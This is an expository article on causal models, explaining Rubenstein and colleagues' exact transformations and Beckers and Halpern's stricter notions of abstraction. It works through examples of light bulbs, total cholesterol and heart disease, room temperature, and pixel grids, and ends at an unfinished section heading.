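# Exact and approximate transformations between causal models

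## Causal models and the problem of describing one system at two levels

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system that lets us predict what will happen if someone changes part of it. An ordinary statistical model describes only which values tend to occur together. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) define the field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions and note that it needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis.

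Most systems can be described by more than one causal model. One could in principle describe a litre of gas by the motion of each of its roughly 10²² molecules, or by its temperature and pressure alone. Statistical physics explains why the shorter description works for gases, but other fields often lack such a theory. A neuroscientist records the average activity of a brain region, and a physician reads a single total from a blood test, usually without proof that the average or the total behaves like a cause. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the problem by defining a detailed model and a simpler one as consistent if they agree in their predictions about interventions. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022), a review of the definitions, calls the detailed model low-level and the simpler one high-level.

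### Equations, noise and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from other variables and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise. Some papers call it a structural equation model. The noise terms stand for influences from outside the model. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a room that has a window and two light bulbs:

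- B₁ = E₁
- B₂ = E₂
- L = OR(B₁, B₂, E₃)

B₁ and B₂ equal 1 when the corresponding bulb is lit and 0 when it is dark. L equals 1 when there is light in the room, which happens if at least one of the three inputs to OR equals 1. E₃ can stand for daylight through the window. Each noise term is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the room is dark only when all three are 0, and the probability of light is 7/8.

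An intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values by replacing their equations. Removing the first bulb, written do(B₁ = 0), replaces the equation B₁ = E₁ with B₁ = 0 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. The probability of light falls to 3/4, or to 1/2 if both bulbs are removed. Once its parameters are fixed, a structural causal model implies a family of joint distributions, one for each intervention, whereas an ordinary statistical model implies only one.

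Textbook definitions of causal models usually permit an intervention on any variable. Rubenstein and colleagues instead make a list of allowed interventions part of the model. In their example, nobody can reach the light switch and there are no curtains, but someone can take out the bulbs. The list therefore has four entries: do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, interpret the list more loosely as the interventions one cares about, perhaps because one can control the variables. On either interpretation, the choice of list matters because a simplification that predicts correctly for a short list can fail for a longer one.

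The list of interventions also has an order. One intervention extends another if it keeps all the other's settings and adds more. Removing both bulbs extends removing the first, and every intervention extends doing nothing. The order is only partial because neither single removal extends the other. Physically, it reflects the fact that a person can take out one bulb and later the other without undoing the first step. Rubenstein and colleagues want a high-level model to respect this order, since otherwise two steps that combine freely in the detailed model could contradict each other in the simple one.

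### Observational, interventional and counterfactual questions

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining. An observational question (seeing) about the room is "How likely is the room to be light, given that the first bulb is dark?" An interventional question (doing) is "How likely is the room to be light if someone removes the first bulb?" A counterfactual question (imagining) is about a particular occasion, such as one when the first bulb was lit, the second was dark and the room was light. The question is then "Would the room have been light without the first bulb?"

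In the model above, the observational and interventional answers are both 3/4. They differ under confounding, which occurs when a cause outside the model influences two variables inside it. Suppose both bulbs are on one circuit that has power half the time, so E₁ and E₂ are always equal. Seeing the first bulb dark now means the power is off, so the second bulb must also be dark and the probability of light is 1/2. Removing the first bulb gives no information about the power and does not affect the second bulb, so the probability of light under do(B₁ = 0) is still 3/4.

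Confounding appears in the equations as dependence between noise terms. Many definitions of a causal model rule out such dependence, but Rubenstein and colleagues permit it because deleting a variable that influenced two others generally leaves those two with shared noise.

If the noise is again independent, the observations fix E₁ = 1 and E₂ = 0 but leave E₃ at even odds, because the first bulb alone accounts for the light. To answer the counterfactual question, we keep those values, replace the equation for B₁ with B₁ = 0, and solve again. The light now depends on E₃ alone and has probability 1/2. The interventional answer was 3/4 because it averages over the second bulb's possible states. Beckers and Halpern call a full setting of the noise a context. In their terms, a counterfactual question holds the context fixed while the intervention changes. Rubenstein and colleagues define consistency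 for interventional questions and leave counterfactual ones to later work.

### Cycles and the need for a unique solution

If no variable influences itself through a chain of others, one can solve the equations in order, and each setting of the noise yields exactly one state. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that a model with feedback loops may have no solution or several, and that an intervention can turn a model with a unique solution into one without.

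For example, let A = B, B = A + C and C = A − E, where E is noise. The first two equations force C = 0, and the third then gives A = B = E, so there is exactly one solution. Intervening to set C to 0 removes the third equation and reduces the other two to A = B, so A and B can take any shared value. Setting C to 1 instead requires both B = A and B = A + 1, which no numbers satisfy, so the model makes no prediction under either intervention.

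Rubenstein and colleagues require the equations to have a unique solution, with probability one over the noise, under every allowed intervention. A cyclic model that fails this requirement may meet it if fewer interventions are allowed. Zennaro's review makes the simpler assumption that there are no cycles.

### What a function of the variables inherits

A high-level description begins with a state map τ, a function that maps each low-level state to a high-level state. Suppose an observer of the room can count lit bulbs but cannot tell them apart. The state map sends (B₁, B₂, L) to (N, L), where N = B₁ + B₂.

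Every distribution over the original variables then yields a distribution over the new ones, called the pushforward. The pushforward probability of a high-level state is the total probability of all the low-level states that τ maps to it. With independent noise and no intervention, N equals 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Removing the first bulb makes N equal 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Repeating the calculation for each allowed intervention gives a family of four distributions over (N, L).

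No causal model over N and L generates this family. Any intervention in such a model would hold N or L constant, yet both still vary after the first bulb is removed. Doing nothing in the high-level model cannot produce that distribution either, because it already has to match the untouched room, where two bulbs can be lit. If the list contains only "do nothing" and "remove both", this problem does not arise, since removing both bulbs is do(N = 0) and leaves light with probability 1/2 at either level.

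### Total cholesterol and heart disease

The standard example of a bad high-level variable is total cholesterol. Blood carries cholesterol in several forms, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is usually said to lower it. Researchers once treated the total as the variable that mattered. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, experimenters assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and some found that a higher total increased heart disease while others found that it reduced it. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) attributes part of this disagreement to uncertainty about exactly how the diets changed the total.

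Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, put numbers on the problem. The coefficients are invented, and the variables are best read as deviations from an average patient. LDL and HDL vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and a heart-disease score has mean 2 × LDL − HDL. Someone who records only the total and the score, and fits a line to the data, finds that the score rises by 1/2 for each unit of total. Three diets that all raise the total by one unit give different results:

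| Diet | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises LDL only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Raises HDL only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Raises both equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

In general, if the total is set to t and LDL is l, then HDL is t − l and the mean score is 2l − (t − l) = 3l − t. Because do(total = t) fixes t but not l, it has no single effect. The fitted line matches the third diet because, in the untreated population, LDL and HDL each contribute half of a high total on average. The line correctly summarizes the observed data but poorly predicts the effects of the other two diets.

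The argument would hold even if HDL had no effect, because the mean score would then be 2l, which t does not determine either. The ambiguity disappears only if the two components have the same coefficient. The causal evidence for LDL includes genetic data. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 0.81 for heart attack or coronary death per 10 mg/dL of genetically lower LDL, with the same figure for variants of two different genes.

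The analysis goes back to *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004), which presented the case as hypothetical. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when choosing a variable's value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. An ambiguous intervention is therefore an intervention on a macro-variable (a high-level variable computed from several low-level ones) that can be carried out in several low-level ways with different effects.

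In their version, LDL and HDL are each low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high. Setting the total to medium gives a probability of heart disease of 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. Their figures imply a rate of about 0.48 in the whole population and about 0.61 among people observed to have a medium total. Setting the total to medium can therefore raise or lower the risk, and neither way of doing it produces the observed 0.61. An honest answer, they suggest, is to report the whole range, to put prior probabilities on the underlying values, or to reply "can't tell". A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would produce one number, correct for the diet or drug tested, without showing that reaching the same total another way would have given a different one.

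Spirtes and Scheines also describe a harmless case, in which heart disease has probability 0.3 whichever component is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium then has a determinate effect on heart disease, but it may still have an indeterminate effect on another illness that HDL alone causes. Whether a macro-variable is usable therefore depends on which outcomes the model includes.

Putting LDL, HDL and the total into one model to avoid choosing a level creates a problem, as Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) point out in *Causal Models with Constraints*. A standard model allows simultaneous interventions on all its variables, so it allows one that sets LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, which is arithmetically impossible. They extend the formalism with constraints such as total = LDL + HDL, and with an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation. If an intervention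 sets the total and disconnects only LDL, then LDL changes by the full amount. Disconnecting both LDL and HDL leaves many solutions, which is the formal version of the ambiguous intervention.

The other remedy is to specify in advance how people will change the total. If every allowed diet raises LDL and HDL in the ratio three to one, then in the invented model l = 3t/4 and the mean score is 5t/4. The effect of the total is then well defined, though it differs from the 1/2 in the observational data. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to state how each high-level intervention is carried out at the low level. Restricting the diets to a set with comparable effects can yield a smaller error than allowing every diet.

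The specification should come before the experiment. Otherwise, a defender of the total-cholesterol model could dismiss any result that contradicted it by saying that the diet had not really been an intervention on total cholesterol. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as a given intervention only when its outcome matches the model's prediction, then no experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data.

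Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the cholesterol dispute to an invalid simplification of a sound model, and they consider three kinds of simplification. A modeller can drop variables, for instance by relating cholesterol to heart disease while ignoring stress and the other chemicals in the blood. A modeller can also replace a group of variables with one function of them, such as using average activity in a few brain regions to represent 100 billion neurons. Or a modeller can keep only the state in which a changing system settles, as when a chemist records the final ratio of reactants to products and ignores the course of the reaction. They judge all three by whether the simplified, high-level model is an exact transformation of the original, low-level one. This means that intervening in the low-level model and then mapping the result up gives the same distribution as mapping the intervention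 up and performing it in the high-level model.

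## Exact transformations: when two causal models agree about interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues pair the state map τ with an intervention map ω, which takes each allowed low-level intervention to an allowed high-level one.

Let P_low(i) be the distribution over low-level states under intervention i, and let P_high(k) be the distribution over high-level states under intervention k. Write τ(P) for the pushforward of a distribution P. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model under τ if some ω meets these conditions:

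- τ(P_low(i)) = P_high(ω(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i.
- ω is surjective, meaning that every allowed high-level intervention equals ω(i) for at least one i.
- ω is order-preserving, meaning that if j extends i, then ω(j) equals or extends ω(i).

The equation in the first condition compares two routes from a low-level intervention i to a distribution over high-level states. On the first route, we perform i in the low-level model to get P_low(i), then apply τ. On the second, we translate i into ω(i), then perform ω(i) in the high-level model to get P_high(ω(i)). As Beckers and Halpern put it, both routes must end at the same place for every i on the list.

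The order condition applies in one direction only. If it also applied in reverse, two interventions with the same image under ω would each have to equal or extend the other, and so would be identical. Different low-level interventions could then never map to the same high-level intervention, but ignoring such differences is much of the reason for having a high-level model.

Rubenstein and colleagues ask only that a suitable ω exist. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) instead defines exactness for a particular pair of τ and ω, and also covers interventions that change a variable's equation without fixing its value. Using a high-level model requires a particular ω, because ω specifies which physical actions count as which high-level intervention.

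### A room with two switches

Suppose someone in the room with two bulbs and a window can now reach the switches, and either sets both or does nothing. The low-level list of interventions contains doing nothing and the four settings of (B₁, B₂). The state map again replaces the two bulbs with N, the number lit, and keeps L.

The proposed high-level model has two equations:

- N = F₁, where F₁ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4
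- L = 1 if N is at least 1, and L = F₂ otherwise, where F₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of F₁

Its list contains doing nothing, do(N = 0), do(N = 1) and do(N = 2). For each low-level intervention, the table gives the result of the first route and the high-level intervention that ω assigns.

| Low-level intervention i | Mapped distribution over (N, L) | ω(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0): 1/8; (0, 1): 1/8; (1, 1): 1/2; (2, 1): 1/4 | Nothing |
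| do(B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0) | (0, 0): 1/2; (0, 1): 1/2 | do(N = 0) |
| do(B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0) | (1, 1): 1 | do(N = 1) |
| do(B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1) | (1, 1): 1 | do(N = 1) |
| do(B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1) | (2, 1): 1 | do(N = 2) |

The first row comes from counting the eight equally likely noise settings. In one, everything is dark; in one, there is only daylight; in four, exactly one bulb is lit; and in two, both are. On the second route, the high-level model gives N = 0 with probability 1/4, which F₂ splits into 1/8 dark and 1/8 light. It gives N = 1 with probability 1/2 and N = 2 with probability 1/4, and there is light in both cases, so the two distributions match.

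With both bulbs off in the low-level model, the only possible source of light is daylight, which gives light with probability 1/2. Under do(N = 0) in the high-level model, L equals F₂, so the probability of light is also 1/2. In the remaining rows, at least one bulb is lit, and the probability of light is 1 in both models. Every high-level intervention appears in the last column, so ω is surjective. The only extensions among the low-level interventions are from doing nothing to setting the switches, and ω preserves them. The high-level model is therefore an exact transformation, even though it does not distinguish the two ways of lighting a single bulb.

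### Why ω must be surjective and preserve order

Without surjectivity, a high-level model could contain interventions that nobody can carry out, and its predictions about them could be arbitrary. Suppose we remove the two settings with exactly one lit bulb from the low-level list but keep do(N = 1) on the high-level one. Suppose we also change the high-level equation for L so that, when N = 1, there is light only if F₁ = 1. This has no effect in the undisturbed room, where N equals F₁, or under do(N = 0) and do(N = 2). Under do(N = 1), it lowers the probability of light from 1 to 1/2. That prediction is wrong about real bulbs, but the two models still agree on every intervention left on the low-level list. Surjectivity excludes such cases. In Rubenstein and colleagues' terms, if the low-level model is "rooted in reality", meaning that its interventions correspond to physical actions, then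 so is the high-level one.

Their argument for order preservation uses two algebraic examples, which one can picture as models of a room's temperature. In the first, their Example 7, X₁ is the effect of the weather, X₂ is the effect of an air conditioner, and X₃ is the temperature relative to some baseline:

- X₁ = E₁
- X₂ = E₂, where E₂ = −E₁
- X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + E₃

Let E₁ be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let E₃ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, for instance because a visitor may be warming the room. The air conditioner exactly cancels the effect of the weather. The allowed actions are to do nothing, switch off the air conditioner, or switch it off and insulate the room so that the weather has no effect. The state map keeps the net effect Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and the temperature Y₂ = X₃.

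The high-level model is Y₁ = F₁ and Y₂ = Y₁ + F₂, where F₁ and F₂ are independent and have the same distributions as E₁ and E₃. Its list of interventions contains doing nothing and do(Y₁ = 0).

| Low-level intervention | Y₁ | Y₂ | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 or 1 | do(Y₁ = 0) |
| do(X₂ = 0) | −1 or 1 | Y₁ plus 0 or 1 | Nothing |
| do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0) | 0 | 0 or 1 | do(Y₁ = 0) |

All the distributions match and ω is surjective. But ω maps doing nothing to do(Y₁ = 0), which holds the net effect at zero, and maps switching off the air conditioner, do(X₂ = 0), to doing nothing. This breaks the order, because do(X₂ = 0) extends doing nothing, but its image, doing nothing, does not extend do(Y₁ = 0).

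No other high-level model over Y₁ and Y₂ would fix this. Both variables vary when the air conditioner is off, so ω has to map turning it off to doing nothing. Because ω preserves order, it must also map doing nothing to doing nothing. The high-level model would then need two different distributions for when nothing is done.

Example 8 shows why ω must preserve order and not merely map doing nothing to doing nothing. Let X₁ now be a heater that always adds one degree, and let X₂ be the weather, which adds −1 or 1 with equal probability. The equation for X₃ and the state map stay the same. The allowed actions are to do nothing, to insulate the room, or to insulate it and switch off the heater.

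| Low-level intervention | Y₁ | Y₂ | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 or 2 | Y₁ plus 0 or 1 | Nothing |
| do(X₂ = 0) | 1 | 1 or 2 | do(Y₁ = 1) |
| do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0) | 0 | 0 or 1 | do(Y₁ = 0) |

The high-level model Y₁ = 1 + F₁, Y₂ = Y₁ + F₂ reproduces every row, and ω maps the empty intervention to the empty intervention. In the actual room, someone can insulate the walls in spring and switch off the heater in summer without touching the insulation. But ω maps the first step to do(Y₁ = 1) and the two steps together to do(Y₁ = 0), which contradicts do(Y₁ = 1). Someone relying on the high-level model would conclude that they had to undo the first step. Dropping the intervention that only insulates the walls from the list removes the contradiction and makes the transformation exact.

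### Order and composition

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, argue that a condition stronger than order preservation may be more natural. When two interventions performed in sequence set the same variable, the later setting replaces the earlier one. The condition requires that performing two low-level interventions in sequence and translating the result give the same answer as translating each one and performing the translations in sequence. Lorenz and Tull show that this implies order preservation. An intervention j equals or extends i exactly when performing i after j changes nothing, and if the map respects sequences, the same holds for their translations.

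The converse fails. Suppose a computer has two power supplies, A and B, both normally working, and the high-level model has a single variable Y, which equals 1 if at least one supply works. Disconnecting either supply alone leaves Y at 1, so ω maps both actions to doing nothing. It maps disconnecting both to do(Y = 0). All the distributions agree, ω is surjective, and it preserves order, so the transformation is exact. Yet disconnecting A and then B turns the computer off, while translating each step separately gives doing nothing twice. The order condition doesn't rule this out because neither single disconnection extends the other. Exactness guarantees correct predictions for each intervention on the list, but translating a sequence step by step can still give a wrong prediction.

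### Chains of transformations and causal consistency

Composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation. Suppose τ₁ and ω₁ map a low-level model to an intermediate one, and τ₂ and ω₂ map the intermediate model to a high-level one. Rubenstein and colleagues prove the result by applying τ₁ and then τ₂ to the states, and ω₁ and then ω₂ to the interventions. The combined intervention map is surjective and order-preserving because ω₁ and ω₂ both are. For any low-level intervention i, τ₁ maps the distribution under i to the intermediate distribution under ω₁(i), and τ₂ maps that to the high-level distribution under ω₂(ω₁(i)), as the definition requires.

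In the room with two switches, one could then replace N with a variable D that equals 1 if any bulb is lit. Both do(N = 1) and do(N = 2) become do(D = 1), and L = OR(D, F₂). This second step is exact, so the model over D and L is an exact transformation of the original three-variable model without further checking. A modeller can therefore simplify in small steps. Rubenstein and colleagues do this in proving their theorems on dropping variables, where they remove one variable at a time.

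Their causal consistency theorem concerns the effect of adding a further intervention to an existing one. For low-level interventions i and j, where j extends i, the theorem can be drawn as a diagram with two rows. The upper row contains three low-level distributions (undisturbed, under i, and under j), and the lower row contains the three corresponding high-level distributions. Arrows along each row represent adding an intervention, and arrows from the upper row to the lower one represent applying τ. The theorem states that all paths between the same two points give the same result.

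Exactness already guarantees that τ takes each upper distribution to the one below it, so we only need to prove that the lower row has an arrow from the second distribution to the third. This arrow means that one can reach ω(j) from ω(i) without undoing any part of ω(i), which follows from order preservation. For example, suppose that people may also bring a torch into the room, do(L = 1), with or without setting the switches. Someone who has turned both bulbs off can then add the torch, which takes the high-level model from do(N = 0) to do(N = 0, L = 1). At both levels, the probability of light rises from 1/2 to 1.

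Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that anyone interested only in the high-level variables can reason with the high-level model alone. For example, someone predicting how heating a gas affects its pressure doesn't need to calculate the new motion of every molecule and then average. They also hold that statements such as "raising temperature increases pressure" are meaningful only if the transformation is exact, because only then are the high-level variables causal entities in their own right.

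This stronger claim makes being a cause depend on the list of interventions. The number of lit bulbs, N, counts as a cause when people always set both switches. It doesn't count as one when they can remove a single bulb and leave the other to chance, although the bulbs and the light behave the same way in both cases. One can accept that the list of interventions affects which questions N can be used to answer without concluding that N stops being a cause when someone hides the switches.

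### Why mapped distributions may fit no causal model

Each mapped distribution corresponds to a low-level intervention, which may not have a high-level counterpart. Removing a single bulb has none, so no structural causal model over N and L generates the family of distributions in that case.

The same problem arises in an example by Beckers and Halpern, in which 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign that can run either of two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with the totals for three groups of 33. Interventions on the advertisements are the same in both models. But making the third voter vote yes generally changes the first group's total without setting it to a particular value. Beckers and Halpern stress that the example works only because the list of allowed interventions excludes those on individual votes.

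Even when a variable is constant, a causal model may not exist. Suppose the second bulb is inside a cupboard, so that L = OR(B₁, E₃), and there is daylight one time in ten. The only available action switches the first bulb off and the second on. Afterwards, N always equals 1 and the room is light with probability 1/10. Since L still varies, the action can only correspond to do(N = 1).

In the undisturbed room, N = 1 and L = 1 occur together with probability 1/4 + 1/40 = 11/40. The first term is for the visible bulb alone, and the second is for the hidden bulb and daylight. In those cases N is already 1, so in any structural causal model over N and L, setting N to 1 changes nothing and the room stays light. The probability of light under do(N = 1) must therefore be at least 11/40, but the mapped distribution gives only 1/10.

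### What the definition leaves out

Two models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. Suppose that a patient takes a drug with probability 1/2, and that an independent noise term E is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one model, the drug does nothing, and the patient recovers if E = 1. In the other, the patient recovers only without the drug if E = 1, and only with it if E = 0. Both models give a recovery rate of 1/2 with the drug and without it, and they also agree when nobody intervenes and when an intervention fixes recovery. Each is therefore an exact transformation of the other, with τ and ω as identity maps. But if a patient did not take the drug and did not recover, then E = 0 in both models, so the drug would have made no difference according to the first model and would have led to recovery according to the second.

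The definition allows this because it compares distributions separately for each intervention, without holding the noise fixed from one to the next. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses a condition that requires the models to coincide for every setting of the noise, which this pair would fail. Lorenz and Tull define a separate notion of counterfactual abstraction.

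Other work starts from a low-level model and constructs the high-level answers. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives an algorithm that fills in the low-level details that τ discards and then runs the low-level equations on them. The paper defines consistency for individual queries, and the resulting model is consistent with the low-level one on all high-level counterfactual queries. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) sketches another method, which requires probabilities for the low-level values that could correspond to each high-level value and for the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention.

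The definition also provides no way to choose among exact transformations. At one extreme, every model is an exact transformation of itself. At the other, τ can send every low-level state to a single high-level state and ω can send every intervention to doing nothing, which is also exact but produces a useless model. The definition also puts few constraints on the form of τ. Zennaro notes that a high-level model may have states that correspond to no low-level state, and that one low-level variable may contribute to several high-level ones. No explicit map connects the causal arrows of the two models, so only the requirement that the distributions match constrains the arrows. Beckers and Halpern consider the definition too weak for similar reasons.

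In another respect it is strict, because the two models must agree exactly. A high-level model that gives the probability of light as 0.501 instead of 0.5 under one intervention is not exact, and neither is one that gives 0.9. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one, and they suggest requiring the distributions to be only approximately equal. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) does this by defining the error as the largest distance between the results of the two routes.

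## Stricter definitions of abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues intended exact transformations to relate a detailed model to a simplified one. Beckers and Halpern show that the definition of an exact transformation also accepts pairs of unrelated models. They start from such pairs and tighten the definition in stages.

### Agreement for every distribution over the noise

Any two models, even one of a thermostat and one of an election, can be exact transformations of each other if their interventions and noise are restricted enough. In each model, let doing nothing be the only allowed intervention, and let the noise take one particular setting with probability 1, so that the model has a single possible outcome. A state map that sends every state of the thermostat model to the election model's one outcome then turns the thermostat model's distribution into the election model's distribution.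 This makes the election model an exact transformation of the thermostat model, and a similar map in the other direction makes the thermostat model an exact transformation of the election model.

The trick works because exactness constrains the high-level model only in situations that have positive probability under some allowed intervention. Beckers and Halpern therefore compare the equations without fixing a distribution. For a given τ and ω, the high-level model is a uniform transformation of the low-level one if, for every distribution over the low-level noise, there is a distribution over the high-level noise that makes the transformation exact.

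The two drug models from the previous section agree about every intervention when E is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the second is not a uniform transformation of the first. If E is certain to be 1, the first model, in which the drug does nothing, predicts recovery with and without the drug. The second model, in which the drug always makes a difference, cannot predict this under any distribution over the noise.

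The new definition still allows Beckers and Halpern's pair of unrelated models, although they say it excludes the pair. If τ maps every thermostat state to the same election outcome, then fixing the election's noise at the setting that produces this outcome makes the transformation exact for any distribution over the thermostat's noise. Excluding the pair requires a condition on τ, which they add at the next stage.

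Uniform transformations have a useful equivalent form. Write M_low(u, i) for the state that the low-level model produces in context u (a full setting of the noise) under intervention i, and define M_high in the same way. Then the high-level model is a uniform transformation exactly when some function c from low-level to high-level contexts satisfies

τ(M_low(u, i)) = M_high(c(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i. To find c(u), put all the probability on u. The low-level outcome under each intervention is then certain, so the matching high-level distribution gives probability 1 to contexts with the corresponding outcome. If there are only countably many interventions, at least one high-level context has the right outcome under all of them, and it can serve as c(u). Conversely, if c exists, applying it to any low-level noise distribution gives a high-level distribution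 that works.

In the room where people set both switches, c maps (E₁, E₂, E₃) to F₁ = E₁ + E₂ and F₂ = E₃. The count of lit bulbs therefore passes this test too.

### Computing the intervention map from the state map

Uniform transformations still leave the modeller free to choose ω. Let X₁ be a switch and X₂ a lamp. In the first model, the lamp follows the switch, so X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = X₁. In the second, they are unconnected, so X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = U₂. Suppose neither model allows the empty intervention. The first allows only interventions that set the switch, and the second allows only interventions that set both the switch and the lamp to the same value.

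Under any of these interventions, the switch and the lamp both take the chosen value. If τ leaves states unchanged and ω pairs do(X₁ = x) with do(X₁ = x, X₂ = x), each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Yet the switch controls the lamp in only one of them. τ and ω are mismatched, because τ changes nothing while ω turns an intervention on the switch into an intervention on both variables.

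In a second example, the "high-level" model has more detail than the low-level one. It consists of any low-level model plus a variable S that influences all the other variables. When S = 1, the original equations apply, and when S = 0, the equations can be anything. If τ adds the entry S = 1 to each low-level state, the high-level model is a uniform transformation of the low-level one, even though its behaviour when S = 0 corresponds to nothing in the low-level model.

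Beckers and Halpern solve both problems by requiring τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state comes from some low-level state, and by computing ω from τ. For each low-level intervention do(X = x), they apply τ to every low-level state in which X = x. If the resulting set is exactly the set of high-level states in which some variables Y have values y, then ω maps do(X = x) to do(Y = y), which is the only candidate. Otherwise, the intervention has no high-level counterpart.

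The table applies this recipe to the room, where τ maps (B₁, B₂, L) to (N, L).

| Low-level intervention | Values of N that remain possible | Values of L that remain possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 | Nothing |
| do(B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0) | 0 | 0, 1 | do(N = 0) |
| do(B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0) | 1 | 0, 1 | do(N = 1) |
| do(L = 1) | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | do(L = 1) |
| do(B₁ = 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | No counterpart |

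The recipe does not use the equations, so it counts a state with a lit bulb and a dark room as possible, although no context produces one. It recovers the ω chosen by hand in the previous section. It also explains why removing a single bulb was a problem there, since the removal rules out N = 2 but does not determine whether N is 0 or 1.

A high-level model is a τ-abstraction of a low-level one if:

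- τ is surjective.
- Some surjective function c from low-level to high-level contexts satisfies the equation above, with ω computed from τ.
- The high-level list of interventions consists of exactly the images of those on the low-level list.

The switch and lamp example no longer qualifies as an abstraction. Because τ is the identity map, ω must map do(X₁ = x) to itself, and in the unconnected model this intervention leaves the lamp at U₂. The enlarged model and the map from every thermostat state to one election outcome also fail to qualify, because neither state map is surjective.

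Order preservation now follows automatically. Adding settings to an intervention can only shrink the set of states that remain possible, and therefore the set of their images, so the high-level intervention keeps its settings and may gain more. Doing nothing always maps to doing nothing. The example of the air conditioner and the heater, which Rubenstein and colleagues used to justify a separate order condition, therefore needs no special treatment.

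### Allowing every high-level intervention

A modeller can still make a τ-abstraction succeed by omitting low-level interventions that would make it fail. Strong abstraction prevents this by requiring the low-level list to contain every intervention to which the recipe assigns a high-level counterpart. These counterparts must also include every possible high-level intervention.

Beckers and Halpern show how demanding this is using the example of an object in the earth's gravitational field. The low-level model has a velocity V, a height H and a mass M, each set by its own noise term. The high-level model has the kinetic energy K = ½MV² and the potential energy P = 9.81 × MH, which are also set only by noise. Suppose that without any intervention V = H = M = 1, so K = 0.5 and P = 9.81.

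| Low-level intervention | Actual K and P | Counterpart | High-level prediction for K and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 and 9.81 | Nothing | 0.5 and 9.81 |
| do(M = 2) | 1 and 19.62 | Nothing | 0.5 and 9.81 |
| do(V = 1, M = 2) | 1 and 19.62 | do(K = 1) | 1 and 9.81 |
| do(V = 2, H = 1, M = 1) | 2 and 9.81 | do(K = 2, P = 9.81) | 2 and 9.81 |

The second row shows their objection. With the mass fixed at 2, suitable velocities and heights can still produce any combination of energies, so the recipe treats the change of mass as having no effect, although it doubles both energies. The third row fails for a related reason. Setting both velocity and mass fixes the kinetic energy, but the new mass also changes the potential energy, which do(K = 1) does not change.

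The energy model is a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting all three variables at once. One could also allow do(V = 0), since stopping the object sets K to 0 and leaves P unchanged at both levels. However, the model can then no longer be used to predict the effect of raising the kinetic energy alone, because different ways of raising it have different effects on P.

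Another of their examples can be pictured with lamps. Two rooms each have a lamp, X₁ and X₂, and a corridor lamp X₃ lights both rooms. The high-level variables Y₁ = OR(X₁, X₃) and Y₂ = OR(X₂, X₃) record whether each room is light. Every high-level intervention has a low-level version. For instance, turning off X₁ and X₃ makes the first room dark. But turning off the corridor lamp alone leaves every combination of Y₁ and Y₂ possible, so the recipe equates it with no intervention. If each lamp is independently on half the time, both rooms are dark with probability 1/8 when nobody intervenes and 1/4 when the corridor lamp is off. The high-level model has only one distribution without interventions, so it cannot match both probabilities. Allowing only interventions that keep the corridor lamp off makes the two levels agree again.

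Sometimes the high-level variables also constrain each other. Consider a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and let UH and LH be the numbers of black pixels in the upper half and the left half. The halves share the upper-left quarter, so UH and LH cannot differ by more than 2,500. One way to set UH to 2,500 is to blacken the upper-left quarter and whiten the upper-right one, which leaves LH between 2,500 and 5,000. Doing the reverse leaves LH between 0 and 2,500. Neither action is an intervention on UH alone.

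Beckers and Halpern therefore allow only interventions that set every pixel in both halves, which fix UH and LH together. The resulting model is a τ-abstraction, provided that its states include only those where UH and LH differ by at most 2,500, but it is not a strong one. They note that it may still suit someone studying a visual effect that depends on both counts. Someone who needs only the total number of black pixels in the combined region can use a single variable for that total, which gives a strong abstraction.

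### Separate groups of low-level variables

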